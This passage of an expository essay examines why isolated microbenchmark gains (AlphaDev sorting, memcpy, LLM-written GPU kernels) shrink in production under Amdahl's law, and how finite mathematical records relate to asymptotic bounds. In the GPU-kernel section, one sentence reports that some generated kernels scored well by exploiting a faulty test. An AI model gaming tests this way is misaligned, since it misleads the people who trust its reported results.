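| Slowest of the 5,602 | 10.9 ms (5,614) | 982 ms (5,623) | 1,595 ms (5,623) |
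| Handwritten, with branches | 27.7 ms (5,618) | 829 ms (4,833) | 1,362 ms (5,212) |

The ranking changes a good deal. Neri's entry ranks 4,483rd when tested alone and first in mergesort, though the ranks exaggerate the change because thousands of programs lie within a few tenths of a millisecond of each other. The instruction counts also show that the entry covers two different programs. The 18-instruction network did better alone, but the 15-instruction program with the lookup table did better inside both full sorts, so a designer choosing between them by microbenchmark would have picked the wrong one for either sort.

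Alone, Neri's best program was slower than AlphaDev's, the opposite of what Neri had measured on other machines with other compilers.

When timed alone, the handwritten routine with branches took at least two and a half times as long as any of the 5,602 shortest programs. Inside quicksort, however, more than 750 of those programs were slower than the handwritten routine, and the slowest made the whole sort take 18% longer. A routine can therefore be much faster in a microbenchmark and still slow down the sort that uses it. Most of the shortest programs, though, were faster than the handwritten routine in both full sorts.

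The rankings of routines that sort four items also depend on whether they run alone or inside quicksort. The vector-shuffle routine was the fastest of about 4,000 programs when it ran alone, at 8.8 milliseconds, but ranked 1,877th inside quicksort. Ullrich and Hack's entry ranked second alone and first inside quicksort, though that entry may refer to a different program in each test.

Aly, Jensen and ElAarag (2025), in *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks*, used AlphaDev's routines to help sort arrays of 10,000 to a million items. With the routines for six, seven and eight items as base cases, merge sort ran at least 1.5 times as fast on random arrays. Quicksort gained much less. Its best configuration was about 1.25 times as fast on 10,000 random items, with a smaller advantage on larger arrays, and several others made almost no difference.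 Their ordinary merge sort splits the array down to single items, so almost any reasonable small sort would have saved it some of that work. They did not test an ordinary sorting network or insertion sort as a base case, so the results don't show how much of the speed-up came from AlphaDev's programs.

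## From microbenchmarks to production systems

A microbenchmark runs a routine in isolation, whereas a working program runs it briefly between stretches of unrelated code, often on data the processor has not used recently. Even a change that speeds up the routine in both settings may speed up the whole program only slightly, because most programs spend most of their time on other work.

### What isolation hides

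In *automemcpy* (2021), Chatelet, Kennelly and colleagues at Google studied this problem for memcpy, the C routine that copies a block of bytes. They generated and timed 290 versions, and acknowledged what their benchmark left out.

The team deliberately kept all the benchmark's data in the processor's fastest cache, which makes results reproducible and comparable between processors. The benchmark therefore leaves out the time that real programs often spend waiting for memory.

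Repetition also trains the branch predictor, the part of a processor that predicts which way each branch will go so that work on that path can start early. If a benchmark repeats the same input, the processor comes to predict every branch correctly, and the branches take almost no time. Chatelet and colleagues therefore randomized the copy sizes and addresses.

They had no such remedy for the instruction cache, which holds recently used code. A benchmark's code is small enough to stay in this cache, so long routines have an unfair advantage. In a large application, a long routine pushes out other code that the application then has to fetch again, so its length can slow the code around it even when it hardly affects the routine's own latency. The team's hand-assembled memcpy takes up 377 bytes, against 765 for one of the versions in glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. It omits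 some of glibc's techniques but runs faster on Google's workloads, and the team thinks its small size helps.

In *Profiling a warehouse-scale computer*, Darago, Hazelwood and colleagues (2015) measured live jobs on more than 20,000 machines in Google's data centres over three years and found significant stress on instruction caches. The Computing Community Consortium (2015) noted that these jobs complete significantly fewer instructions per cycle than SPEC, a standard suite of benchmark programs, and spend more time waiting for instructions to arrive.

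### Which inputs are typical

Chatelet and colleagues sampled running programs at Google and found that 96% of memcpy calls copied 128 bytes or fewer. Designers of earlier routines had usually optimized for throughput, the number of bytes copied per second, which matters most for long copies. The team optimized for latency and code size instead.

The fastest routine for one program can be among the slowest for another. On Google's workloads, the slowest of the generated routines relied almost entirely on a special copying instruction. But h264ref, a video encoder in the SPEC suite, copies either no bytes, one byte or a great many at a time, and its fastest routine uses the special instruction for every copy of two bytes or more. All these routines copy correctly, and which one is fastest depends only on the mix of copy sizes.

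The order of the input also affects sorting speed. Google's programs often sort the field numbers of structured messages, which tend to be nearly in order already. *Changing std::sort at Google’s Scale and Beyond* (2022) reports that LLVM's libc++ sorted ascending input 4.5 times as fast as the GNU library did. When Google switched to libc++, the time its programs spent sorting fell by "dozens of percent". A benchmark that uses only random arrays, like the one behind AlphaDev's library figures, can't detect an advantage on ordered input.

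### Where the code sits in memory

Timings can also depend on details that few people would think of as part of the program, such as the order in which the linker joins the compiled files. In *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009) tested whether gcc's O3 optimization level makes programs faster than O2, and repeated the comparison for each program with only the link order changed. On a Core 2 processor, O3 could make the benchmark program perlbench 7% slower or 8% faster than O2, depending on that order.

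Changing the link order moves code to different addresses. In a simulated processor, the team traced one program's speed to whether a busy loop fitted into a single cache line, the unit in which a cache stores data. Environment variables, the text settings that the operating system passes to a program, also affected speed because longer settings shift the program's data in memory. O3's effect on another benchmark ranged from a 12% slowdown to a 9% speed-up, depending on how many characters the team added to a variable that the benchmark never used.

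Repeating the measurement doesn't help. The team ran each configuration five times and got consistent results, but those results still depended on an accident of layout. Most programs were less sensitive than these two. The median gap between the best and worst link orders was 2% on the Core 2 and 8% on the older Pentium 4. Current processors may behave differently.

Even the smaller figure matters here, because AlphaDev's routines changed the library's sorting time by at most 2.8% on arrays of 262,144 items. Layout could explain the loss on floats that Mankowitz and colleagues left unexplained, and it could just as well explain some of the gains.

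Mytkowicz and colleagues recommend varying the setup at random and averaging the results. Across 484 combinations of link order and environment size, O3 made perlbench 0.7% faster, give or take 0.3 percentage points. They also reviewed 88 papers with experimental evaluations and found that none dealt with this bias adequately. The median speed-up those papers reported was 10%.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a routine takes up a share p of a program's running time, and somebody makes the routine s times as fast. The rest of the program takes as long as before, so the whole program becomes

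1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. The h264ref encoder is a good test of it because Chatelet and colleagues measured every quantity. With glibc's memcpy, copying takes 24.35% of the running time, so p = 0.2435.

| memcpy routine | Speed of memcpy | Whole program, by Amdahl's law | Whole program, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| glibc | 1.00× | 1.00× | 1.00× |
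| Tuned for Google's workloads | 0.96× | 0.99× | 0.99× |
| Tuned for h264ref | 1.80× | 1.12× | 1.11× |

Even a memcpy that took no time at all would make this program only 1/(1 − 0.2435) = 1.32 times as fast.

Few programs spend as much as a quarter of their time copying memory. In the benchmark, the team's hand-assembled memcpy ran 1.22 to 1.42 times as fast as glibc's on six types of x86 processor. In production, this memcpy and matching routines for comparing and filling memory let one of Google's main services handle 0.65% more requests per second. The team estimates a 1% gain across all of Google's machines. If the typical speedup is 1.38, the figure for Intel's Skylake servers, then by Amdahl's law a 1% gain means the three routines use about 3.6% of processor time.

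Darago and colleagues found that a set of common low-level routines uses nearly 30% of processor cycles across Google's jobs. Doubling the speed of all of them would make Google's fleet about 1/(0.7 + 0.15) = 1.18 times as fast. Small shared routines are therefore worth optimizing, since even 1% of a fleet that size is a lot of computers, but the benefit to any one program may be hard to notice. For example, a program that spends a tenth of its time on large integer sorts would gain about 0.1% from a sort that takes 1% less time.

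Chatelet and colleagues used a search to find versions that scored about 10% better than the hand-assembled one on four of the six processor types. They still consider it crucial to test the chosen routine in production.

### How the library's reviewers saw AlphaDev's patch

The patch that added AlphaDev's routines to libc++ went through ordinary code review. LLVM's summary of the patch reports significant improvements in sorting 1 to 262,144 random integers, in benchmarks on isolated machines. But Klauser (2022), in *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*, called the results for four items "generally pretty bad" and asked whether anything could be done.

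O'Dwyer (2022) replied that he assumed nobody really cared how fast the library sorted four items or fewer. He had only glanced at the code, but it seemed to him a good trade to lose some speed on "unrealistically small arrays" and gain some on large ones. Mankowitz and colleagues later published large gains at four items, so the patch may have improved after this exchange, or the two reviewers may have been looking at other configurations.

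AlphaDev became famous for its gains on the smallest arrays, but O'Dwyer was more interested in large arrays, where the gains were far smaller.

### A faster sort that read past the end of the array

Around the same time, engineers improved the library's sort by hand in a different way. They removed branches from partitioning, the step that separates small items from large ones. LLVM's description of the patch gives benchmark gains of up to 50% for numbers and about 10% for other types, such as strings. *Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit* (Kutenin, 2024) reports that Google gained 10% to 15% across its fleet when it deployed the branch-free partitioning. That gain, presumably in time spent sorting, was much smaller than the microbenchmarks had suggested.

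LLVM then withdrew the improvement from version 16 for a reason unrelated to speed. C++ programmers can supply a comparison function that determines which of two items comes first in a sort. The language requires this function to be consistent. For example, no item may come before itself. Some programmers break this rule without noticing. This can happen when floating-point data contains NaN ("not a number"), a value that compares as neither smaller nor larger than anything.

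The danger came from insertion sort, which moves each item left past all the larger ones. If an earlier step guarantees that some item further left is no larger, the loop must stop there, so a fast implementation can skip checking for the edge of the array. With an inconsistent comparison function, the loop may run past the edge and keep reading memory outside the array. The old sort could fail this way too, but a contributor to the discussion explained that the new one used the unchecked loop on shorter arrays.

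In *Revert the bitset sort optimization*, the maintainer ldionne (2023) accepted that the mistake was technically the user's. But he knew that such functions existed in real programs and was unwilling to ship a change that made them dangerous with no way to detect the problem. LLVM later added checks that catch the bad reads. The developer who added them estimated that 99.9% of users leave such checks switched off.

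The new sort would have passed verification that it puts every array in order, because the proof would have assumed a valid comparison function. Withdrawing the sort let faulty programs keep appearing to work, which the specification did not promise.

Google's engineers ran into a similar reliance on the order of tied items. C++ lets a sort leave equal items in any order, and an exact check of sortedness accepts every such order. When the engineers changed the sorting algorithm, many tests failed because they compared a program's output with a saved copy. *Changing std::sort at Google’s Scale and Beyond* calls this an instance of Hyrum's law, which says that with enough users, somebody will depend on every observable behaviour of a system, whatever its documentation promises. To find such cases, the team added a debugging mode that shuffles the array before sorting it.

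### The rewrite of 2024

In August 2024, LLVM merged a clean-up of its sorting code that, among other changes, simplified how the library chooses between branching and branchless routines for three, four and five items. Three weeks later, Di Bella (2024) reported that sorts of 300 items or fewer had become about 20% slower. Kornienko (2024) reported a slowdown of 5% to 25%, depending on the platform. He also found that arrays of more than 5,000 items sorted 1.3 to 2 times as fast, but said this gain did not matter to his team, whose production code sorts smaller arrays. On 20 September, another developer, eaeltsin (2024), wrote that the uncertainty was blocking internal releases, and LLVM reverted the change that day.

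A month later Kutenin, who had helped develop Google's new sort, defended the rewrite, which had repaired a fault introduced on 1 February 2023 that he and his colleagues had missed. He also doubted the evidence from small arrays, because "microbenchmarks can lie as the memory is hot". In practice, he argued, removing branches could help even with a few hundred items. A trained branch predictor would bias microbenchmarks in the direction he suspected, by making code with branches look faster. His own figures for the fleet show that microbenchmarks can also err in the opposite direction.

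LLVM restored the rewrite on 30 October. According to the commit log, it slowed small inputs but was desirable overall because it also fixed an earlier slowdown on larger ones. Much of this dispute was about how much each array size should count. O'Dwyer had been happy to neglect arrays of four items, while Kornienko's team had little use for a large gain on arrays of more than 5,000. Kornienko could weigh the sizes for his own team's programs, but the maintainers of a public library have to choose for users whose arrays they have never seen.

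The rewrite seems to have lasted. A copy of the library's source that codebrowser.dev indexed in May 2026 still has the rewrite's version of the switch that turns on branchless sorting.

### GPU kernels written by language models

In 2025 and 2026, researchers began using language models to write GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on a graphics chip. A common test is KernelBench, in which a model receives a program written in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, and has to produce a faster equivalent. *AdaExplore* (Du, Zhuo et al., 2026) describes a search in which a model proposes kernels, times them and revises the best ones. The search used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, with a limit of 100 steps per task.

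| | Level 2: a few combined operations | Level 3: larger pieces of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed-up over PyTorch | 3.11× | 1.62× |
| Tasks with a speed-up above 1.2× | 77% | 32% |
| Tasks with a speed-up above 2× | 44% | 18% |

The gains shrink as the tasks come closer to whole models. Amdahl's law would explain this drop if the search sped up only some of a model's operations, though Du and colleagues also point out that the larger tasks depend more on high-level design. At level 3, about two thirds of the tasks gained 20% or less, so a minority of large gains accounts for most of the average. Du and colleagues capped each speed-up at 10× to keep a few extreme cases from dominating the average, and they note that earlier work often had no such cap.

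These tests also take place in isolation. The team fixed the chip's clock speed and timed each kernel 100 times after ten warm-up runs. They compared the kernels with PyTorch's default mode, which an engineer who cared about speed might already have replaced.

FlashInfer-Bench addresses some of these limitations. It takes its tasks and input sizes from production language-model services and includes fast kernels written by experts. On one task, RMSNorm, which rescales a list of numbers to a standard size, the best generated kernel was 7.22 times as fast as PyTorch's but only 1.75 times as fast as the expert's. The expert's kernel was therefore about 4.1 times as fast as PyTorch's (7.22/1.75).

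The value of the new kernel depends heavily on the baseline. If a service uses the expert's kernel and spends 5% of its time on RMSNorm, replacing that kernel makes the service 1/(0.95 + 0.05/1.75) = 1.02 times as fast. If the same service still used PyTorch's version, RMSNorm would take about 18% of its time, and the new kernel would make it 1.18 times as fast. The expert's kernel would have provided most of that improvement without any search. Still, beating an expert by 75% on a realistic task is a substantial result for a small model. Du and colleagues caution that compute-intensive kernels written by experts for particular hardware remain hard to beat.

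Some generated kernels in this field have scored well by exploiting a faulty test, so those cases are not failures of an exact check.

Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve, the system that found the 48-product scheme, to improve the rule that divides large matrix multiplications into pieces for the company's chips. In 2025 the company reported that the new rule made its matrix multiplication kernels 23% faster on average and cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. By Amdahl's law, those kernels must have taken up about 5% of the training time, so even infinitely fast kernels could have cut it by only about 5%. In a 90-day training run, a 1% saving is nearly 22 hours on every chip.

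## Records in small dimensions and questions about all dimensions

A search program in pure mathematics can only score finite cases, such as a set of points in eight dimensions, but the search is often motivated by an asymptotic question, about how some quantity grows as the dimension increases without limit. A record in one dimension helps answer that question only if a theorem extends it to other dimensions. Such a theorem exists for cap sets, but the same rule is false for kissing numbers. Even for cap sets, the theorem can give a weaker bound from a new record than from an old one.

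### Cap sets and their growth rate

The 3ⁿ lists of n digits, where each digit is 0, 1 or 2, form a space in which points are added digit by digit modulo 3, so that 1 + 2 = 0. Every line in this space has exactly three points, and three different points lie on a line when they add up to zero. A cap set is a set of points that contains no complete line. In four dimensions, the 81 points correspond to the cards of the game SET. The largest cap set there has 20 points, so up to 20 cards can lie on the table without a valid set among them.

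Checking a cap set is easy and exact. For every pair of points, a program computes the third point on their line and confirms that the set does not contain it. A set of 512 points has 130,816 pairs.

If r(n) is the size of the largest cap set in dimension n, the growth rate is the limit of r(n)^(1/n) as n increases. Omar Fawzi, one of FunSearch's developers, calls the growth rate the "main question" in his slides *FunSearch* (2026) and describes particular values of n as "also of interest".

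Finite cap sets give lower bounds on the growth rate through a simple product. Write a point of one cap set A followed by a point of another, B. If three of the combined points add up to zero, their A parts add up to zero and so do their B parts. Since neither A nor B contains a line, the three A parts must be the same point, and likewise the three B parts. The combined set is therefore a cap set too. As Hametner and Tyrrell (2026), in *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields*, explain, one can repeat this as often as one likes. A cap set of m points in dimension n yields one of mᵏ points in dimension nk, and

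(mᵏ)^(1/(nk)) = m^(1/n),

so the growth rate is at least m^(1/n).

### A record that left the bound where it was

FunSearch is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model rewrites short programs and an evaluator scores them. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, used it to look for large cap sets. Each program gave every point a priority. A fixed procedure then added points in order of priority, skipping any that would complete a line, and the score was the size of the resulting set. In dimension 8, four of 140 runs reached 512 points, compared with the previous record of 496.

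The table gives the largest known cap sets, as listed in Holden (2026), *Large caps in F₃⁹ and F₃¹¹*, with the lower bound that each implies. The sizes up to dimension 6 are the true maxima.

| Dimension n | Points m | Lower bound on growth rate, m^(1/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 2.115 |
| 5 | 45 | 2.141 |
| 6 | 112 | 2.196 |
| 7 | 236 | 2.183 |
| 8 | 512 | 2.181 |
| 9 | 1,104 | 2.178 |
| 10 | 2,432 | 2.181 |
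| 11 | 5,744 | 2.197 |

FunSearch's record raised the growth-rate figure for dimension 8 from 2.172 to 2.181, but the 112-point cap set in dimension 6 had long given 2.196. A cap set in dimension 8 would need at least 540 points to beat that. The record therefore added nothing to what mathematicians knew about the growth rate, even though the search worked as its designers specified and the check was flawless.

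The entries for dimensions 9 and 11 are Holden's own records from November 2026, which replaced sets of 1,082 and 5,504 points. The set in dimension 11 has 30 more points than the 5,714 needed to overtake the 112-point set.

One of Holden's methods shows how much the two questions can differ. It starts from a cap set of s points that stays the same when one swaps the digits 1 and 2 in two chosen coordinates. If c of the points have zeros in both of those coordinates, the method produces a cap set of 4(s + c) points in a space with two more dimensions. For the 112-point set, c = 16, so the method gives 4 × 128 = 512 points, which are FunSearch's cap set in different coordinates. For the older 236-point set, c = 40, which gives the new record of 1,104.

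Repeating the step multiplies c by four each time, so k repetitions give 4ᵏ(s + kc) points in 2k extra dimensions. Starting from 236 points, two repetitions give 5,056 points in dimension 11, fewer than the old record. As k grows, the growth rate of these sets falls toward 2, the same rate as the set of all lists of zeros and ones. The method matches or sets the record in dimensions 8 and 9 but does not help with the asymptotic question.

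### The search that did raise the bound

Romera-Paredes and colleagues also wanted a better growth rate, so they had FunSearch look for a different object, called an admissible set. The product rule builds one large cap set from copies of a small one. Yves Edel's construction joins many different products together, and an admissible set specifies how to join them.

Start with three small cap sets A₀, A₁ and A₂ in the same dimension. Choose them so that two points from A₀ and one from A₁ or A₂ never add up to zero, and neither does one point from each. An admissible set consists of code words in the digits 0, 1 and 2, such as

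022, 102, 110.

The word 102 stands for all points made of a point from A₁, then one from A₀, then one from A₂. If three points come from the three different words, their middle parts come from A₂, A₀ and A₁, so they cannot add up to zero. If two points come from 022 and one from 102, their first parts are two points from A₀ and one from A₁, which cannot add up to zero either. The other combinations work the same way, so the three products together form a cap set.

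In general, every word must have the same number of nonzero digits, and no two words may have them in exactly the same positions. For any three words, there must also be a position where their digits are 0, 1, 2; 0, 0, 1; or 0, 0, 2. A program can check these conditions exactly, and the score is the number of words.

FunSearch first found a complete set of 792 words of length 12, which raised the lower bound on the growth rate from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The team read the winning program and saw that it treated the 12 positions as four groups of three, and that rotating the digits within a group left the set unchanged. They then searched only for sets with this kind of symmetry, which made much longer words feasible. A set of 3,003 words of length 15 raised the bound to 2.2195, and a set of 237,984 words of length 24 raised it to 2.2202.

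*Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) points out that this asymptotic result also came from a single finite object. Both searches optimized the size of a finite object. For the second, the team chose one whose size could be used in Edel's construction to improve on the best bound, not just a weaker one.

Hametner and Tyrrell proved that for every cap set, some higher dimension contains one with a better growth rate, so taking products of a given cap set can never reach the best possible rate. Their proof uses words with a single 0 each, like the three above. From m points in dimension n, it builds r × m^(2r−2) points in dimension 2nr, where the plain product would give m^(2r). The new set is larger when r exceeds m². Applied to the best lower bound at the time, this construction made a difference only at the 452nd decimal place.

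### Where the growth rate stands

Tyrrell's *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets* (2022) recounts the progress before FunSearch, and two later papers bring it up to date.

| Year | Construction | Lower bound on growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Calderbank and Fishburn | 2.2101 |
| 2004 | Edel | 2.2174 |
| 2022 | Tyrrell | 2.2180 |
| 2023 | FunSearch | 2.2202 |
| 2025 | X-evolve | 2.2203 |
| 2026 | Lu | 2.2292 |

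*X-evolve* (2025) used a language model to find 1,270,863 admissible words of length 27. It also reported that longer words within the same construction brought shrinking gains: 0.0006 from length 15 to 21, 0.0002 from 21 to 24, and 0.0001 from 24 to 27.

The larger improvement came from changing the construction. Lu (2026), in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*, allows the small building blocks to contain complete lines, which earlier methods forbade, and uses a recursive scheme to keep lines out of the final set. The scheme uses a family of 352 subsets of a 14-element set. Lu raises the bound from 2.22887 to 2.22921 by feeding each bound back into the construction, and certifies the last step by comparing whole numbers.

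The best upper bound on the growth rate is 2.7551, which Ellenberg and Gijswijt proved with algebra. Finding larger cap sets cannot lower it, and even knowing the exact maximum in one dimension helps very little. A space of dimension n + 1 splits into three layers of dimension n, so r(n + 1) is at most 3r(n), and repeating this step shows only that the growth rate is at most 3. Yet the upper bound was the result that had consequences elsewhere. *Proof of the Erdős-Szemerédi sunflower conjecture* (2026) notes that one case of that conjecture, which is about families of sets, was settled by showing that the growth rate is below 3, something no record in dimension 8 could have shown.

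The true growth rate therefore lies between 2.2292 and 2.7551. FunSearch closed about 0.4% of the gap that existed in 2023. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, credit FunSearch with "solving the open cap set problem". That is wrong whether the problem means finding the growth rate, which is still unknown, or finding the largest cap set in dimension 8, since nobody has shown that 512 is the maximum.

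### Kissing numbers

The kissing number in dimension d is the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. It is 6 in the plane and 12 in three dimensions. Mathematicians know the exact value only in dimensions 1 to 4, 8 and 24, according to *Structure of kissing arrangements in R¹²* (Takhanov, Assylbekov and Yun, 2026).

Dimension 11 has attracted much automated search. In 2025, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 balls, one more than the mathematician Mikhail Ganzhinov had found. HIIT's *Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds* quotes Ganzhinov as calling the lower bound for that dimension "still quite weak" and expecting it to go well beyond 600. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents sharing ideas on a common platform had reached 604 by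 May 2026. The upper bound is 868, according to the survey *Conic optimization for extremal geometry* (2025).

None of this says anything about how kissing numbers grow, because the product rule fails. Represent each ball by the direction in which it touches the central one, as a vector of length 1. Two balls do not overlap if their directions are at least 60 degrees apart, which means that the inner product of the vectors is at most 1/2. Now try to combine a vector x from one arrangement with a vector y from another, dividing by √2 to restore the length. Two combined vectors that share x and use neighbouring vectors y and y′, with inner product 1/2, have the inner product

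(1 + 1/2)/2 = 3/4,

so their balls overlap. One can instead put the two arrangements in perpendicular spaces, but then the numbers of balls add up and do not multiply. With k copies of the record arrangement, that gives 604k balls in dimension 11k.

The true numbers grow exponentially with the dimension d. In an arrangement with no room for another ball, every direction lies within 60 degrees of some ball's direction. The directions within 60 degrees of one ball cover roughly (√3/2)^d of the sphere, so there must be at least about (2/√3)^d balls, or 1.155^d. In 1978 Kabatiansky and Levenshtein proved an upper bound of about 1.32^d. *The entrywise calculus and dimension-free positivity preservers* (2025) describes later work up to 2025 that improved this bound by constant factors, which do not change the base. In September 2026 Murtagh reported in *OpenAI cracks the hidden math that keeps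 your texts from turning to gibberish* that OpenAI had broken a 48-year-old barrier in the related problem of packing spheres in high dimensions.

The formula for cap sets is false for kissing numbers. Applied to the record in dimension 11, it would give a growth rate of at least 604^(1/11), or about 1.79, which is far above the upper bound of 1.32.

Researchers have continued to set records in 2026. Takhanov and colleagues found an arrangement of 841 balls in dimension 12, beating the record of 840 that had stood since 1971. *A new lower bound for the kissing number in 19 dimensions* (2026) gives an arrangement of 11,948 balls. Other papers improve the bounds for whole ranges of dimensions, such as *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31* (2026) and *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61* (2026). In the construction for dimensions 49 to 61,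 improving one shared ingredient raises all thirteen bounds, so progress transfers between these dimensions but not beyond 61.

### Patterns that someone proves

A finite search can also reveal a pattern that people then prove. The clearest example is the scheme for multiplying a skew-symmetric matrix by a vector, which Fawzi and colleagues inferred from AlphaTensor's solutions for sizes 3 to 6.

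The algebra is short enough to give in full. Here aⱼᵢ = −aᵢⱼ, so the diagonal is zero. For each pair i < j, compute the product

wᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ(bⱼ − bᵢ).

Swapping i and j changes the sign of both factors, so wⱼᵢ = wᵢⱼ and one product works for both rows. For each i, the method then multiplies bᵢ by the sum of column i of the matrix to get qᵢ. Entry i of the answer is the sum of all the w's that involve i, minus qᵢ.

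This takes n(n − 1)/2 products for the w's and n for the q's. One of them is unnecessary, because the w's and the q's have the same total, so the last w follows by subtraction. The count is

n(n − 1)/2 + n − 1 = (n − 1)(n + 2)/2,

or 5 products for n = 3 and 20 for n = 6. Nothing in the argument depends on n. The search contributed the idea, and these few lines of algebra did what no number of further records could have done.

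### Finite objects inside general proofs

Sometimes mathematicians have already proved that any finite object of a certain kind would settle a general question, and they only need to find the object. Hardness proofs in computer science often have this form. Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025), in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, used AlphaEvolve on the problem of splitting a network's nodes into four groups so that as many links as possible run between groups. To show that such a problem is hard, one takes a problem already proved hard and replaces each of its constraints with a copy of a small network, called a gadget. Because the same gadget works for every constraint, one finite gadget is enough to prove a statement about networks of all sizes. AlphaEvolve's gadget showed that it is NP-hard to guarantee a result within a factor of 0.987 of the best possible, down from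 the previous figure of 0.9883.

A similar problem is to find the largest exponent θ such that two sets of whole numbers, A and B, can have about |A| different sums but at least |A|^θ different differences. Every known lower bound starts from one well-chosen finite set. A 2007 construction gave a bound of 1.14465, AlphaEvolve's gave 1.1584, and another soon afterwards gave 1.17305. The best upper bound is 4/3.

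The same approach produced a bound on the matrix multiplication exponent ω, the smallest power of n that describes how the number of operations needed to multiply two n×n matrices grows with n. Applying any finite scheme recursively gives an upper bound on ω, and the scheme with 48 products for 4×4 matrices gives log₄ 48, or about 2.792. Like FunSearch's 512 points, this record yields a bound for all sizes, but one much weaker than the existing bound, which is about 2.371.

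Those better bounds come from an optimization problem about a different object. Alman and colleagues proved that if any solution, optimal or not, satisfies the problem's constraints and has the value Ω, then ω ≤ Ω. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (August 2026), Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues enlarged the problem from about 25,000 adjustable numbers to 7 million and solved it with methods from machine learning, which improved the bound by about 0.000097. They then had AlphaEvolve rewrite the optimization program, which raised the total improvement to 0.000162 and gave ω < 2.371177.

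An optimizer works with rounded numbers, so its output might violate a constraint by a tiny amount and prove nothing. The team therefore certified the final solution in rational arithmetic, which uses exact fractions. One quantity in the constraints has no exact formula, so they replaced it with an upper bound. This can only make the constraint harder to satisfy, so a solution that passes the stricter test also passes the original. The objective was nearly identical to the goal of a better bound on ω. OpenAI has since claimed that ω is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026).

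### How often searches lead to general results

In the broadest study, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner (2025) ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known construction for most of them and improved on it for several. In some instances it generalized from a finite number of input values to a formula valid for all input values. The team could encourage this by scoring a program on a range of sizes instead of one. For a problem about sets that contain a line in every direction, other Google systems then proved the formula and formalized the proof. Such general results were in the minority.

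*Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026), which describes experiments with FunSearch, similarly reports that programs trained on a fixed set of instances tend not to generalize well to others. The objective rewards a high score at the training sizes, and a program can achieve one with tricks that work only at those sizes.

FunSearch's results on bin packing are an exception. The task is to pack items, as they arrive, into as few bins as possible. Romera-Paredes and colleagues evolved a rule on instances of one size and tested it on larger ones. From the smallest benchmark to the largest, the rule's excess over a theoretical minimum number of bins fell from 5.30% to 2.47%, while that of a standard rule, best fit, fell only from 5.81% to 4.94%. This is good evidence, though not proof, about random inputs of the kinds tested, and it leaves open how the rule would do on the worst possible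 input.

A search can also miss an improvement in a small dimension that a theorem would extend to all high dimensions. Elsholtz and Roth (2026), in *A tower of reducible sets and new lower bounds*, study sets without three equally spaced points, in arithmetic modulo any fixed number. An earlier theorem turns certain sets in one fixed dimension, which they call reducible, into large sets of this kind in all high dimensions. A set is reducible if its points can be removed one by one without ever removing the midpoint of two that remain. The best known reducible set in two dimensions covered 7/24 (0.2917) of a square. Wagner reported in November 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found many constructions of about that area and none better. A year later, Elsholtz and Roth found one that covers 0.2943.

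The better square accounts for the smaller part of their advance, raising the density per dimension from 0.5401 to 0.5425. They reached 0.5550 by building a tower of sets in ever higher dimensions, which no search confined to two dimensions could have found, however high it scored.

By 2026 AI systems were also answering asymptotic questions without first setting a record. Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and most mathematicians believed that square grids were essentially the best arrangement. An internal model at OpenAI disproved this with an infinite family of arrangements. A single finite arrangement would not have been enough, because the belief was about how the number of pairs grows with n.

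### When the record is the goal

A question about a single dimension can be interesting regardless of what happens in higher ones. In 1694, Isaac Newton and David Gregory disagreed about the kissing number in three dimensions. Newton said it was 12 and Gregory suspected 13, and a complete proof that Newton was right came only in 1953. For someone who plays SET, the relevant cap set problem is the one in dimension 4. Programs that multiply matrices use only a few levels of recursion, so the number of products in a small scheme matters more for them than ω does.

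People can also learn about a dimension from a record in it. Takhanov and colleagues got from 840 balls to 841 in dimension 12 by first studying the older arrangements. They discovered that they could continuously deform parts of these arrangements to get infinitely many different ones with 840 balls, and they used this freedom to choose a starting point for the computer search. FunSearch produced its cap set as a short program, and the team used the program to work out an explicit description by hand. The cap set's size did not help with the growth rate, but three years later it reappeared as two of the three layers of Holden's 1,104-point set.

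Romera-Paredes and colleagues reported the record in dimension 8 and the bound on the growth rate as separate results, from separate searches. If they had run only the first search, hoping to improve the bound, the size of a cap set in dimension 8 would have been a poor proxy. For the question of how large cap sets in dimension 8 can be, size was a direct measure rather than a proxy.

*The Endless Exam* (2026) goes further and makes finite records the goal. This benchmark gives AI models open problems such as cap sets, kissing numbers and small matrix multiplication schemes, and measures how much of the gap between the published record and a proven upper bound a model can close. For cap sets in dimension 11 it lists a record of 5,504 and an upper bound of 16,857, so Holden's 240 extra points close 2.1% of the gap. That percentage probably understates the improvement, because the upper bound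 is three times the one for dimension 10, by the argument about layers, and the true maximum may be far below it.

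## Asymptotic speed and usable speed

A proof can determine a growth rate exactly without giving people anything faster to run. In late 2026, AI systems answered three of the best-known questions about growth rates, but none of the answers has yet led to a faster program. They found that the matrix multiplication exponent is 9/4, that the Fourier transform takes about n times the square root of log n operations, and that the logic problem 3-SAT does not need exponential time.

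Computer scientists call an algorithm galactic if its running time grows more slowly than its rivals' but it becomes faster only on inputs larger than anyone will ever have. Vitalik (2026), in *What AI math is like*, judges that most, though not all, of the algorithms AI has recently discovered are galactic.

### How a constant sets the crossover

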